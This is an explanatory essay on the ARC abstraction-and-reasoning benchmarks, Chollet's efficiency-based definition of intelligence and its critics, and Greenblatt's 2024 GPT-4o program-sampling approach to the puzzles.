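# Program Synthesis and the ARC Benchmarks as Evidence That AI Lacks an Ingredient

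## The ARC puzzles and two views of how AI advances

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of small visual puzzles that tests whether a machine can work out a rule that is new to it. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, released it in 2019 because he thought the field was measuring the wrong thing. A chess program may play well because its makers supplied enormous numbers of practice games, in which case its rating is weak evidence of how well it would handle an unfamiliar problem. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skill, and offered ARC as a first attempt at measuring it.

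The puzzles have since become central to a wider dispute. Chollet holds that language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, store many skills but are poor at acquiring new ones. He proposes some form of program synthesis, which means building a new procedure for each new problem. His critics think that larger and better-trained models will be good at acquiring new skills, or already are.

Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop started a competition around the puzzles in 2024, and according to ARC Prize, it became a non-profit foundation in 2025. The benchmark now has three versions. ARC-AGI-1 is the 2019 original under a new name (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system about as adaptable as a person). ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder puzzles in the same format, and ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, puts the test-taker into interactive environments.

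### A task worked by hand

An ARC-AGI-1 task consists of a few demonstration pairs and, usually, one test input. Each pair shows an input grid and the output grid that the task's unstated rule produces from it. Grids range from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. Chollet counted an average of 3.3 demonstration pairs per task and a median grid size of 9 by 10 cells. The test-taker must construct the missing output, choosing its height, width and the colour of every cell, and every cell must be correct. Chollet originally allowed three tries per test input, while Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) allow two in *ARC Prize 2024*. The score is the fraction of tasks solved, and each task follows a different rule.

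Here is a task invented for illustration, smaller than most real ones. The digits stand for colours, and 0 is black, the background.

```
      Pair 1                  Pair 2               New input
2 0 0      0 0 0       0 1 0      0 0 0       5 0 9
0 0 3  ->  0 0 0       0 0 0  ->  0 1 0       0 0 0  ->  ?
0 0 0      2 0 3       0 8 0      0 8 0       3 0 0
```

Most people will see it as a picture of falling: every coloured cell drops straight down until it lands on the floor or on another coloured cell. In pseudocode:

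```
for each column:
    tiles  = the non-black cells, read from top to bottom
    blanks = height of the column - number of tiles
    new column = that many black cells, then the tiles
```

In the new input, the first column has a 5 and, below a gap, a 3. The procedure returns that column as one black cell, then the 5, then the 3. The middle column stays black and the 9 moves to the bottom of the third column, so the rows of the answer are 0 0 0, 5 0 0 and 3 0 9.

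Both pairs also fit a different rule, which sorts the numbers in each column with the smallest at the top. On the new input, that rule wrongly puts the 3 above the 5. A person hardly considers sorting, because colours have no natural order and unsupported things fall. A computer that receives the colours as digits has no such reason to dismiss it. A careful designer would exclude the sorting rule by adding a third pair in which a 6 comes to rest above a 4.

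### Program synthesis

Program synthesis is the task of finding a procedure that reproduces given examples and then applying it to a new case. In the puzzle above, the pairs are the examples and the pseudocode is the procedure. The procedure need not be code, so the sentence about falling cells would also count. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, when a solver adjusts them to fit a single task. Such a broad definition makes it easier to credit any success to program synthesis.

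Program search does this most literally, by generating many candidate procedures and testing each one. Chollet sketched a solver of this type in 2019. Its builder first writes a small programming language with operations for things like finding, flipping, or counting objects, or moving them until they touch. For each task, the solver combines these operations into candidate programs and keeps those that turn the demonstration inputs into their outputs. It then ranks them, by simplicity for example, and submits the answers of the best three. Chollet did not expect the simplest fitting program to be reliably the right one, and the sorting rule shows why, since many programming languages provide sorting as a single command.

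The obvious problem is the number of candidate programs. A language with 100 operations allows 100 million programs of four steps and 10 billion of five. Chollet proposed using a neural network to steer the search towards promising programs.

A solver can also predict the output grid directly from the demonstration pairs and the new input, without first finding a rule, much as a language model predicts the next word. Researchers call rule-finding "induction" and direct prediction "transduction". A program with the right rule gets every cell right on a grid of any size, whereas a predictor can make a mistake at each cell. If a predictor is right 99% of the time per cell and its errors are independent, it will complete a 9-by-10 grid without a mistake about 40% of the time, and a full 30-by-30 grid about once in 8,500 tries. Real errors cluster, so these figures are only rough. Induction can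 also fail, because a solver that has settled on the wrong rule, such as sorting, will be consistently wrong.

Li and colleagues compared the two routes in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024) by training models of the same architecture on the same problems. Writing and running programs worked better for exact computation and for combining several concepts, while direct prediction did better on fuzzier perceptual concepts. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that programs are better at combining concepts because one exact rule can pass its result to another without loss, whereas an approximation built on another approximation becomes less accurate.

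### What the test-taker already knows

No puzzle is free of prior knowledge, as the falling cells show. Chollet's answer was to state what ARC presupposes and keep it to what he called core knowledge priors, basic notions that people have at birth or pick up very early. The term comes from the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's work on infants and children. Chollet listed four groups:

- objects, which hold together, persist when something partly hides them, and affect one another on contact
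- goals, since it helps to see some outputs as the end of a purposeful process
- small numbers, with counting, comparing, adding and subtracting, up to about ten
- elementary geometry, such as lines, symmetry, rotation, scaling, and being inside or outside something

The ARC puzzles deliberately avoid language. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* points out that a test in written English would handicap both a person who knows no English and a machine without heavy training on English text. If the puzzles require only basic knowledge that all test-takers share, differences in scores should reflect differences in reasoning. It is less certain that ARC achieves this. Chollet conceded that the nature of innate human knowledge is an open problem, that the puzzles may not capture it well, and that nobody had yet shown that a high ARC score predicts success at anything else.

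### Public and hidden tasks

The puzzles have to be kept secret to be new to the test-taker. Chollet's 2019 benchmark had 1,000 tasks, of which he held back 200. The total was still 1,000 in 2024, with the hidden tasks in two sets of 100.

| Set | Tasks | Who has access | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400, easier | Everyone | Learning the format and the core knowledge |
| Public evaluation | 400, harder | Everyone | Researchers' own trial runs |
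| Semi-private | 100, harder | The organisers, but the tasks also pass through AI companies' servers | Scoring commercial models |
| Private | 100, harder | The organisers only | Scoring competition entries |

Scores on the private set decided the contests from 2020 to 2024, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1*. In 2024, competition entries ran on a machine without internet access, so the tasks could not leak. That arrangement shuts out commercial models, which run on their owners' computers. To test one, the organisers have to send it the puzzles, and the company could in principle keep them. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the semi-private set dates from mid-2024 and exists to verify scores for these closed models. The organisers accept some risk that this set will leak so that they don't have to expose the private one.

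Public tasks are weaker evidence. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* notes that many language models trained on data from GitHub, a code-sharing site where solutions to the public evaluation tasks are available. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21% on the public evaluation set and 14% on the semi-private one. Leakage cannot fully explain such gaps, because the program that won the first ARC contest in 2020, a brute-force search with no language model, scored 39% on the public set and 17% on the semi-private one. ARC Prize suspected that the public set was easier, and listed small samples and solutions tuned to public examples as other possible causes. Small samples do limit precision, since a true score of 50% has a standard error of five points when measured on 100 tasks.

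### How well people do

The organisers describe ARC as easy for humans and hard for AI, which is true with some qualification. Two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every task.

A much larger study, *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), found lower human scores. It recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks, and gave most of them five puzzles each from the public sets. With three attempts per puzzle, they solved on average 76.2% of the training tasks and 64.2% of the evaluation tasks. With two attempts, the number ARC Prize allows, the evaluation figure was 60.2%. About a sixth of those who worked on the evaluation tasks solved none.

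Yet 790 of the 800 tasks were solved by at least one person, although only about ten people tried each. So people collectively can solve nearly all of ARC, while a typical person solves perhaps two thirds in one sitting. LeGris and colleagues warn that their averages describe online workers paid at a particular rate, not human ability in general. Many participants also quit early, so the true average on the evaluation tasks lies between 55.9% and 68.9%, depending on how they would have done.

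"Human level" on ARC-AGI-1 can thus mean anything from about 60% to nearly 100%, so a claim that a machine has reached it should state which figure it uses. ARC Prize set the threshold for its grand prize at 85%, well above the average worker's score and below those of the two early testers. The large study used public tasks, and if the hidden ones are harder, as ARC Prize suspects, the average worker would do somewhat worse on them.

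### Missing ingredients

A missing-ingredient claim is that existing methods will not reach general AI just by using more data, more computing power and bigger networks, even if these make systems more useful. Chollet and colleagues made such a claim in their 2024 report, writing that between 2020 and early 2024 AI systems grew and memorised more while their generality hardly changed. In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues still thought that new ideas were necessary, such as a way to separate knowledge from reasoning.

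The claim that AI lacks an ingredient needs a date and a list of methods. Between 2019 and 2026, researchers added several techniques that nobody in 2019 would have called more of the same, so one can believe both that Chollet was right in 2019 and that researchers have since found the missing ingredient.

Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* responds to the argument that general AI is far off because language models need a "new paradigm." It asks how big that new paradigm would have to be. Its list of landmarks on the way to current models includes the transformer (the network design behind language models) in 2017 and chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, in 2024. If the missing piece is about that size, general AI is not necessarily far off.

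### Lumpy and granular progress

A separate question is whether progress is lumpy, with most of the gain coming from a few large insights, or granular, with most of it coming from many small improvements. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued for the granular view. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says research on innovation shows mostly small advances, with a bigger one now and then. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he adds that even the rare big advances barely move the overall curve. On AI in particular, he argues on the blog that a system competent across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules. He also reports that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw one reasonable choice of architecture make a huge difference over another.

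On Hanson's view, today's systems may lack a great deal, but no single ingredient accounts for the gap. It is also possible that intelligence depends on a single ingredient that today's systems already have. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, discusses the idea that intelligence depends on one simple algorithm. If nobody has found the algorithm, its discovery might cause a jump in progress. If researchers already have it, they mostly need enough hardware, and progress might well be smooth. AI Impacts considers this argument for a jump weak, since people have invented many simple things and few of them caused jumps.

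Each view implies a different benchmark curve. If an ingredient is missing, scores should level off below human scores as the same method is scaled up; otherwise, they should keep climbing. If progress is lumpy, scores should stay flat for a long time and then rise steeply when one method arrives. Rivals' scores should rise as they copy the method, and removing it should erase most of the gain. If progress is granular, scores should climb through many improvements, none of which matters much by itself.

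AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. The best score in the ARC contests rose from 20% in 2020 to 33% in 2024, so a single advance of 13 points would have counted as four years. The measure doesn't work when earlier scores stayed at zero, because any gain would then count as infinitely many years, and AI Impacts excludes such cases.

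All-or-nothing scoring makes steep curves even harder to interpret. If a task requires ten correct steps, a solver that gets each step right 80% of the time completes 11% of such tasks. At 90% per step it completes 35%, at 95% it completes 60%, and at 99% it completes 90%. Because steady improvement on the steps produces a steep rise in the score, such a rise on ARC is weak evidence of a single large insight until someone has identified the method behind it and measured the score without that method.

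## Chollet's argument that language models cannot learn new skills efficiently

Chollet's 2019 paper distinguished skill from intelligence. By 2024 he was applying this distinction to language models, which he thought had become far more skilled but no more intelligent.

### Buying skill

Someone who plays chess well is probably quick to learn other things too, because they must have used some general ability to learn chess. Chollet pointed out that this inference fails for machines. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, researchers had learned how to build a chess program but very little about human thought. The intelligence was that of the engineers, who had written their own understanding into the program.

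Engineers can also "buy" skill with data, as Chollet put it. His example is a lookup table that stores situations together with the right action for each. Given a new situation, it returns the action stored for the most similar old one. Such a table could play any video game well, because a game can generate unlimited practice data. But adding entries doesn't make the table better at handling situations unlike those it contains. That ability depends on its rule for judging similarity, which stays the same however large the table grows.

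Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 worked much like this table. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and when OpenAI opened it to the public, players below champion level found reliable ways to beat it within days.

He called this kind of ability local generalization, which means handling new examples of a familiar kind. Broad generalization would be handling a whole category of tasks that nobody had foreseen, such as walking into a random kitchen and making coffee. Extreme generalization, which he credited only to humans and possibly some other animals, extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with past ones. He also insisted that a test task should be new to the developer as well as to the machine, since a developer who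 knows the task can program in the answer.

### The definition as a formula

Chollet's definition of intelligence as the efficiency of acquiring skills also has a mathematical version. Its basic quantity is H(s), the length of the shortest program that prints a string of bits s. A million zeros have a low H, because a short program can print them. A million coin flips have an H of about a million, because almost certainly no program that prints them is much shorter than a list of the results. H(s given r) is the length of the shortest program that prints s when it can also read r, so it is small if r contains most of s.

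A program is itself a string of bits, so these quantities can also express how much of a solution a learner already has. Let Sol be the shortest program that performs a task well enough to count as solving it. For the falling-cells puzzle, Sol would be something like the pseudocode, written as tersely as possible. Chollet defines three quantities as fractions of H(Sol):

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Definition |
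|---|---|---|---|
| P | Priors | The share of the solution that the system has before training | (H(Sol) − H(Sol given the untrained system)) / H(Sol) |
| E | Experience | The share that training offers, counting only what is relevant and new to the system | The sum over training steps of (H(Sol given the system) − H(Sol given the system and the new data)) / H(Sol) |
| GD | Generalization difficulty | The share still missing after combining the untrained system with the simplest program that is perfect on the training examples | H(Sol given both of these) / H(Sol) |

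The intelligence I of a system is then:

```
I = average over the tasks in the scope of

        w · θ · Σ [ p · GD / (P + E) ]
```

The scope is the set of tasks that people value and that the system can learn. The weight w is the value people place on a task, and θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it. A curriculum is one possible sequence of training situations, responses and feedback, and p is its probability. The sum Σ covers only the curricula that bring the system up to θ, so a learner that reaches θ half the time loses about half its credit. Without the weights, each task contributes skill times difficulty, divided by priors plus experience. A narrow system could score well over its own scope, so Chollet allows comparisons only between systems with the same scope.

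Generalization difficulty (GD) measures how much a solver would have to add to the simplest account of past examples to handle new ones, since that account may predict them poorly. Chollet's example has two labelled points on a line, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The simplest rule that fits them is "positive numbers are true", but it mislabels a third point, −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. In the falling-cells puzzle, sorting is the simple rule. The paper describes GD as the fraction of the solution that the training program "explains", but its formula gives the fraction left unexplained.

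Suppose, as a toy example, that three systems called Quick, Slow and Prepared end up equally skilled. Sol is 1,000 bits long, w and θ are both 1, and training always succeeds. Quick and Slow each start with 200 relevant bits and can get the other 800 from eight lessons of 100 bits each. Quick retains each lesson after going through it once. Slow has to go through each lesson ten times, and it retains nothing until the tenth, when it retains the whole lesson. Prepared gets no lessons because its developer wrote the solution into it.

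| System | P | E | GD | Final skill | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Slow | 0.2 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Prepared | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An ordinary benchmark would give all three the same score. Slow has ten times Quick's experience because every repetition gives it new information. If Quick were given the repetitions too, its E would stay at 0.8, since they would contain nothing new for it. Prepared scores zero because it had nothing left to work out.

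Chollet stated explicitly in 2019 that priors include only information relevant to the task. If a system has absorbed an entire library and the task is to make coloured cells fall, almost none of the library counts as priors. This affects how a language model's training should be counted.

### Problems with the formula

In *On a measure of intelligence*, the logician Yuri Gurevich (2024) raised a technical objection to Chollet's use of program length. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and Chollet relies on the standard result that switching languages changes it by at most a constant. Gurevich pointed out that this constant can be enormous and can greatly change a ratio of two lengths. For example, if GD is 1 bit divided by 100 bits, it equals 0.01, but in a language that adds a million bits to both lengths, it is almost exactly 1.

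The same shift raises Quick's score in the toy comparison from 0.5 to 1,000.5, Slow's from 0.06 to 122, and Prepared's from 0 to 1,000. Quick still beats Slow by the same factor, but Prepared, which has the answer written in, now scores almost as high as Quick. Nobody would choose such a wasteful language, and Gurevich accepts that one could in principle choose a language with little built-in information. But H would still be impossible to compute. Gurevich also shows that no computable function stays within a fixed distance of H, which is a problem for Chollet's hope that researchers might one day optimise AI systems against a computable approximation.

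Gurevich concluded that the mathematics is not very important to Chollet's approach, but he liked the informal idea. He doubted that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but found it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. He also asked Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, about the definition, and Valiant asked in return what real-world phenomenon it was meant to capture. Chollet himself wrote that many definitions could be valid and that he meant his to be useful. The dispute over language models has used only the informal version, in which a good learner gains a lot of skill from little relevant knowledge and practice.

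### Language models as a store of programs

Chollet made the case against language models in June 2024, on the day he and Knoop launched the ARC Prize. In *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned him for an hour and a half, mostly from the position of people who expect larger models to lead to general AI.

Chollet described a language model as a very large memory that can interpolate between what it stores. It has a fixed number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, so it cannot store everything it reads and has to compress it. It compresses by keeping reusable procedures and expressing new ones in terms of old ones. He called these procedures vector programs, since a neural network works on vectors, which are lists of numbers. On his account, a model answers a question by finding a stored program that fits and applying it. He called this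 program fetching, as opposed to program synthesis.

Chollet gave the example of the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. According to him, models could do this for shifts of three or five, which are common in examples on the internet, but failed at nine. A system that had the general procedure would do equally well with any shift. He gave no error rates, and a model might have the general procedure but carry it out less reliably in unfamiliar cases.

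Patel cited GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which models were scoring about 95%. One problem gives the fractions of a class that are 11, 12 and 13 years old, and asks how many of the 30 students are some other age. To Patel, a model that gets this right is reasoning. Chollet replied that the word has two meanings. It can mean recognising the type of problem, filling in a stored template and running it, and he was happy to call that reasoning. It can also mean building a new procedure from existing pieces when no stored template fits, which he considered far harder.

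Chollet agreed that a larger memory makes a model more useful, and said he had predicted for years that scaling up deep learning would continue to bring improvements, but he denied that it makes the model more intelligent. He argued that the space of possible tasks is infinite, so a model trained on millions of them has still seen about zero percent. The world also keeps changing, so no training set can contain everything the model will meet. If the world were static, he said, evolution would have written a fixed behavioural program into human genes, as he believes it did for many insects, and people would not need intelligence. He dismissed the usual evidence for scaling because it comes from benchmarks that reward memory, so models with larger memories naturally do better on them.

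Patel's most awkward example for Chollet was Gemini 1.5, a Google model that could translate into a language with fewer than 200 speakers after reading a grammar book and a dictionary in its prompt. Chollet assumed that the model had found a template in its vast training data and was reusing it. That may be true, but he could explain almost any success this way, and Patel complained that Chollet calls it interpolation whenever models handle something new.

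Chollet also conceded that language models generalise to some degree, because compression forces them to, and that larger ones learn new patterns from fewer examples. He agreed that models and people lie on one spectrum of generalisation. When Patel suggested that the middle layers of a network might already be doing program synthesis, Chollet answered, "Possibly. Why not?" But he doubted it, because the solution to any ARC task is a very simple program, and models that could synthesise programs would therefore be able to solve ARC. He also argued that a neural network is a big curve fitted to data, which can only generalise locally. He did not prove this, and in the interview he relied mostly on ARC.

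### Search guided by intuition

The definition suggests Chollet's remedy because it separates the system that learns from the program it produces. On this view, an intelligent system writes programs, and the skill belongs to those programs. A program for a single game or puzzle is not itself intelligent, however well it performs.

He told Patel that deep learning and program search have complementary strengths. Deep learning adjusts a curve in small steps, with a signal at each step about which direction is better. This uses computing power efficiently but requires a dense sample of examples. Program search can learn a general rule from one or two examples, but the number of candidate programs explodes.

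Chollet proposed a system that searches for programs, with neural networks guiding the search to keep it manageable. One network would suggest the most promising next step, and another would judge whether to continue with a half-built program or go back. The programs would be built from a learned library of modules, some of them neural networks and others ordinary code. He compared the process to proving a theorem, where a mathematician senses the shape of the proof and then works through the steps. In psychologists' terms, deep learning supplies System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and search supplies System 2, which is slow and deliberate. He thought researchers had all the tools for System 1 and almost none for System 2.

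In 2019, Chollet expected people to write the basic operations by hand, and he considered a good language for core knowledge critical to progress towards general AI. By 2024, he wanted the system to learn most of these operations from examples. This moved his proposal some way towards language models, which he now saw as a rich source of such operations.

### The scores up to mid-2024

Early results seemed to support Chollet. When researchers tried GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, on the public ARC tasks, it solved none of them. ARC Prize reported that GPT-4o, a much more capable OpenAI model from 2024, scored about 5%, although language models had improved enormously on most other tests between 2020 and 2024. Both were base language models, meaning they answered without any extended reasoning beforehand.

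Chollet ran the first ARC competition in 2020, with about $20,000 in prizes, partly to find out whether the benchmark had an easy shortcut. The winning brute-force search reached about 20% on the hidden tasks. Solvers of this type typically build long programs from a set of only 100 to 200 hand-written operations. Chollet told Patel that this approach was still extremely close to the best in 2024. According to Freethink's *LLMs are a dead end to AGI, says François Chollet*, the best score by June 2024 was 34%, compared with 84% for people.

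Jack Cole built the top solver using a language model with only 240 million parameters. Patel noted that frontier models were about a thousand times larger. Cole trained his model on millions of artificially generated ARC-like tasks, then adjusted its weights for each test puzzle using that puzzle's own examples. Chollet credited this last step, called test-time training, with nearly all of the solver's success, and said that such a model solves only 1% or 2% of the puzzles without it.

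This result supports part of Chollet's argument, because it suggests that being frozen seriously handicapped ordinary language models. It fits less well with his claim that researchers must move to a different type of model, since Cole's solver was still a neural network and test-time training still fits a curve to data. Chollet accommodated the result by calling this approach a form of program synthesis with a vast library of vector programs and very shallow recombination, at the opposite end of a spectrum from brute-force search. He expected the best solvers to lie somewhere in between.

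The scores are weaker evidence about scaling than they seem. GPT-3 and GPT-4o are only two data points, and all-or-nothing scoring can hide a lot of progress near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released later that June, scored 14%, nearly triple GPT-4o's score. That is still poor, but if language models had no ability to handle new tasks, their scores should not differ this much unless some had been trained on more puzzles like these.

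### What Chollet predicted

When Patel asked whether the largest language model might reach 80% on ARC within a year, Chollet said he was pretty skeptical, though he did not rule it out. If it happened, he would want to know how, because a company could generate hundreds of millions of ARC-like puzzles and train on them until they overlapped with the test. He would count that as memorisation. He accepted giving a model a tool for running code, and some training on core knowledge, but thought this training should not take tens of millions of tasks.

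Later, Patel asked whether a model that scored 80% would put the field on track for general AI. "Quite possibly, yes," Chollet said, provided that nobody had trained it on material meant to anticipate the test. More generally, he said he would change his mind if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model adapted on the spot to a task that was truly new relative to its training data. This is a reasonable condition, but outsiders can rarely check it, because companies do not publish their training data. Patel remarked that people already had trouble telling whether an example was new to a model.

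Patel and Chollet disagreed most sharply over how hard the missing part would be to build. Patel reported that many believers in scaling accepted that models needed something like deliberate reasoning, but expected to add it within a couple of years by rewarding models for chains of reasoning that reach correct answers. Chollet called the architecture of deliberate reasoning "the very hard and unobvious part" and enlarging the memory the easy part. Knoop expected ARC to take years, and did not think anyone would reach the 85% needed for the $500,000 grand prize in 2024. Chollet revised his view in December 2024, after OpenAI announced the results of its reasoning model o3.

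Chollet's one prediction about the wider economy was that there would be more software engineers in five years. He reasoned that software engineers deal with new problems all the time, so a model that could really handle new problems would make them unnecessary. The number of software engineering jobs in 2029 will be weak evidence about fluid intelligence either way, because Chollet also said that memorisation can automate almost anything that doesn't change, and employment depends on demand for software as well as on what models can do.

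### Does a low ARC score show inefficient learning?

The argument from ARC scores uses the formula. All test-takers see the same few examples, so their experience is equal. The puzzles require only core knowledge, which Chollet says language models certainly have, so the test-takers' relevant priors are roughly equal too. The denominator is therefore the same for everyone, and a difference in scores can only reflect a difference in how well people and models use their priors and experience.

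This conclusion depends on ruling out other causes of failure. Patel suggested that models might have trouble seeing the puzzles, which they received as strings of digits. Chollet answered that the grids are small and easy to write out as a sequence, and that a language model trained on some ARC tasks can solve slight variations of them. This shows that a model can read the grids and represent the solution once it has trained on the task, but not that a model without such training perceives objects in a string of digits as readily as a person sees them in a picture. A model can also find the rule and still fail a task because it gets one cell wrong.

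Using the score as a measure of efficiency has a more basic problem. Chollet wrote in the 2019 paper that a fair comparison should fix a level of skill that both systems can reach, then measure how much experience each needs to get there. He added that efficiency cannot be meaningfully compared between systems that reach vastly different levels of skill. ARC instead fixes the experience and compares the skill. If a model solves 5% of tasks with about three examples each, it might reach 80% with ten examples or need ten thousand, and its ARC score is the same in both cases.

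Chollet knew about this limitation. He listed all-or-nothing scoring among ARC's weaknesses and suggested that a better test would let the test-taker ask for new examples and try answers until it was reliably right, then score it by how much feedback it needed. He also admitted he had not measured the generalization difficulty of any ARC task. So a low ARC score is good evidence that a system cannot infer unfamiliar rules from a handful of examples in this format, but weaker evidence about how fast it learns in general.

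### Pretraining, evolution and childhood

A language model is trained on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes. People inherit the results of evolution, then spend years observing the world and going to school. Patel argued that people therefore learn more slowly than they appear to, since children need years of drill to learn algebra. Chollet replied that school is mostly memorisation, and that people need stored pieces to build new procedures from. Patel thought this was a double standard, because nobody says that a child who can solve any algebra problem has memorised algebra.

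The formula treats people and models alike. It counts as priors any relevant knowledge a system has before it starts a task, whether that comes from genes, childhood or pretraining. By this rule, Chollet's remark to Patel that language models have 100,000 times more knowledge than a person, and still fail at ARC, proves less than it seems to, because almost none of that knowledge is about grids of coloured cells. The comparison depends on whether the models have as much relevant knowledge as people do, and nobody has measured this.

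Chollet argued that humans' innate priors should be small and largely shared with other primates, because evolution passes information into genes slowly, and only about things that stay stable for long periods. Yet his 2019 paper also describes how specialised these priors are. People easily find nearly the shortest route through a small set of points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple algorithm at finding the longest. They are excellent at navigating and packing shapes in two dimensions, worse in three, and unable to cope with four. ARC uses two-dimensional shapes, so it may test people where evolution prepared them best.

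Patel made a similar point about experience, doubting that he would recognise a line bouncing off a wall so easily if he had never played arcade games. He also thought that growing up around such patterns might explain the Flynn effect, the rise in scores on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a puzzle test that resembles ARC. Chollet said that he would count bouncing as core knowledge, and that children acquire most core knowledge through experience in their first three or four years. In 2019 he had described core knowledge as innate. The change doesn't affect his formula, which adds priors and experience together, but it makes the category of core knowledge flexible. If the category includes whatever people pick up early and find obvious, the claim that ARC requires only core knowledge becomes hard to test.

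Chollet supported the comparison with children by saying that a five-year-old could definitely score over 50%. He cited no study, and his estimate looks optimistic next to the 64% that adults averaged in the later study by LeGris and colleagues. He also told Patel that average people scored about 85%, a figure Patel doubted and wanted someone to replicate. Whether adults average 64% or 85%, the gap between them and the models of mid-2024 was very large.

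In his 2019 paper, Chollet argued that a test of intelligence should not correct for what he calls meta-learning priors, the inborn strategies people use to turn experience into knowledge, because they are intelligence itself. People therefore get credit for a way of learning that evolution gave them. If pretraining gives a neural network a better way of learning from a few examples, the same rule should give the network credit for it, however much data the pretraining took. Nothing in Chollet's definition prevents a scaled-up language model from being intelligent. Patel claimed that pretraining produces this kind of ability, and Chollet denied it mainly because of the low ARC scores.

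## The argument that language models already had the ability

The low ARC scores that Chollet relied on came from tests in which ARC Prize gave each model the same basic prompt. GPT-4o solved 9% of the public evaluation tasks this way. It may have failed the rest because it could not work out unfamiliar rules. But it may instead have worked them out occasionally and needed more tries, misread the grids, or lacked practice with this type of puzzle. If so, it already had the ability, and removing these obstacles should produce much higher scores without a new kind of AI.

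### Thousands of programs per puzzle

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried this in June 2024. He had started a few days before Patel interviewed Chollet, after a colleague who had discussed the puzzles with Patel insisted that language models could do better. Greenblatt's *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024) describes the method, which took him about six days to develop:

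1. Show GPT-4o every grid as an image and in several text formats. The text lists which cells have each colour, groups connected cells into shapes, and, if the input and output are the same size, lists the cells that change.
2. Add a few handwritten examples that reason step by step from the demonstration pairs to a rule, and then to a Python program. Tasks in which the grid changes size get a different set of examples from tasks in which it doesn't.
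3. Ask GPT-4o about 5,000 times per task to reason in the same way and write a program.
4. Run the programs on the demonstration inputs and pick the 12 most promising. Show GPT-4o what each one actually produced and ask for a corrected version, about 3,000 times in total.
5. Take the programs that get every demonstration pair right, run them on the test input, and submit the three most common answers.

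Each of GPT-4o's attempts is checked against the demonstration pairs, so it can fail thousands of times on a task and still solve it. A wrong rule that fits every pair, like sorting in the falling-cells puzzle, passes this check, and then only the vote can rule it out.

Greenblatt ran the full method on 100 public evaluation tasks and 100 of the easier public training tasks, none of which he had used to tune his prompts. It solved 50% of the evaluation tasks and 72% of the training tasks with three attempts per task, or 48% and 70% with two. LeGris and colleagues later found that online workers averaged 60.2% on the evaluation tasks with two attempts. Some readers suspected that GPT-4o had seen the public tasks in training, but Greenblatt thought his result on the new semi-private set ruled out a serious problem. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports a score of 43%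 for a version of his method that wrote 2,048 programs per task.

Greenblatt first presented his 50% as a new record because the best earlier solver had scored 34%. But the 34% was on the private set, and the same solver had reached about 52% on the public evaluation set. He agreed that he would not have claimed the record if he had known this. His method also used over 1,000 times as much computing power per task as earlier methods, and the project cost about $40,000, nearly all of it in GPT-4o fees.

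His results for different versions show where the score came from:

| Version | Programs per task | Public evaluation score |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt, with a simple text grid | 1,024 | 25% |
| Best prompt | 1,024 | 30% |
| Best prompt | 2,048 | 34% |
| Four prompts combined | 5,120 | 37% |
| Four prompts combined, plus revision | about 8,200 | 50% |

With the best prompt and no revision, each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points. Going from 30% to 50% this way would take nearly seven doublings, to about 100,000 programs per task. With revision, the method reached 50% with about 8,000. Greenblatt was surprised by how much revision helped, as it fixed about a fifth of the tasks that the method would otherwise have failed. He estimated that even if the gain per doubling held, the full method would need about two million programs per task to reach 70%.

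### What Greenblatt concluded

Greenblatt argued that his result forces people to give up one of three claims:

- Solving half of these tasks requires at least a little learning on each task.
- Choosing among about 6,000 programs is not in itself learning.
- Language models never learn anything while working on a task.

He gave up the last one. He accepted that brute force or training on huge numbers of similar puzzles could solve ARC tasks without interesting learning, but thought his method used neither. Choosing among 6,000 programs works only if the model's guesses are already close. Six thousand random draws from 10 billion possible programs would have about a 1 in 1.7 million chance of including a particular one. He still considered GPT-4o's learning much weaker than a person's, because he needed thousands of samples.

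Some readers objected that the intelligence was Greenblatt's, since he had reshaped the problem to suit the model. In the comments on Redwood Research's blog, he wrote that the solver would do much worse without his careful work and would not work at all without GPT-4o or a similar model. He compared his prompts to teaching, and his text formats to tools that help a blind person see. The wording of the prompts seems to have mattered less than the objection implies, because in his tests the best prompt beat the first by only five points with the same number of programs. But every version included handwritten reasoning, and he did not measure how GPT-4o does without it.

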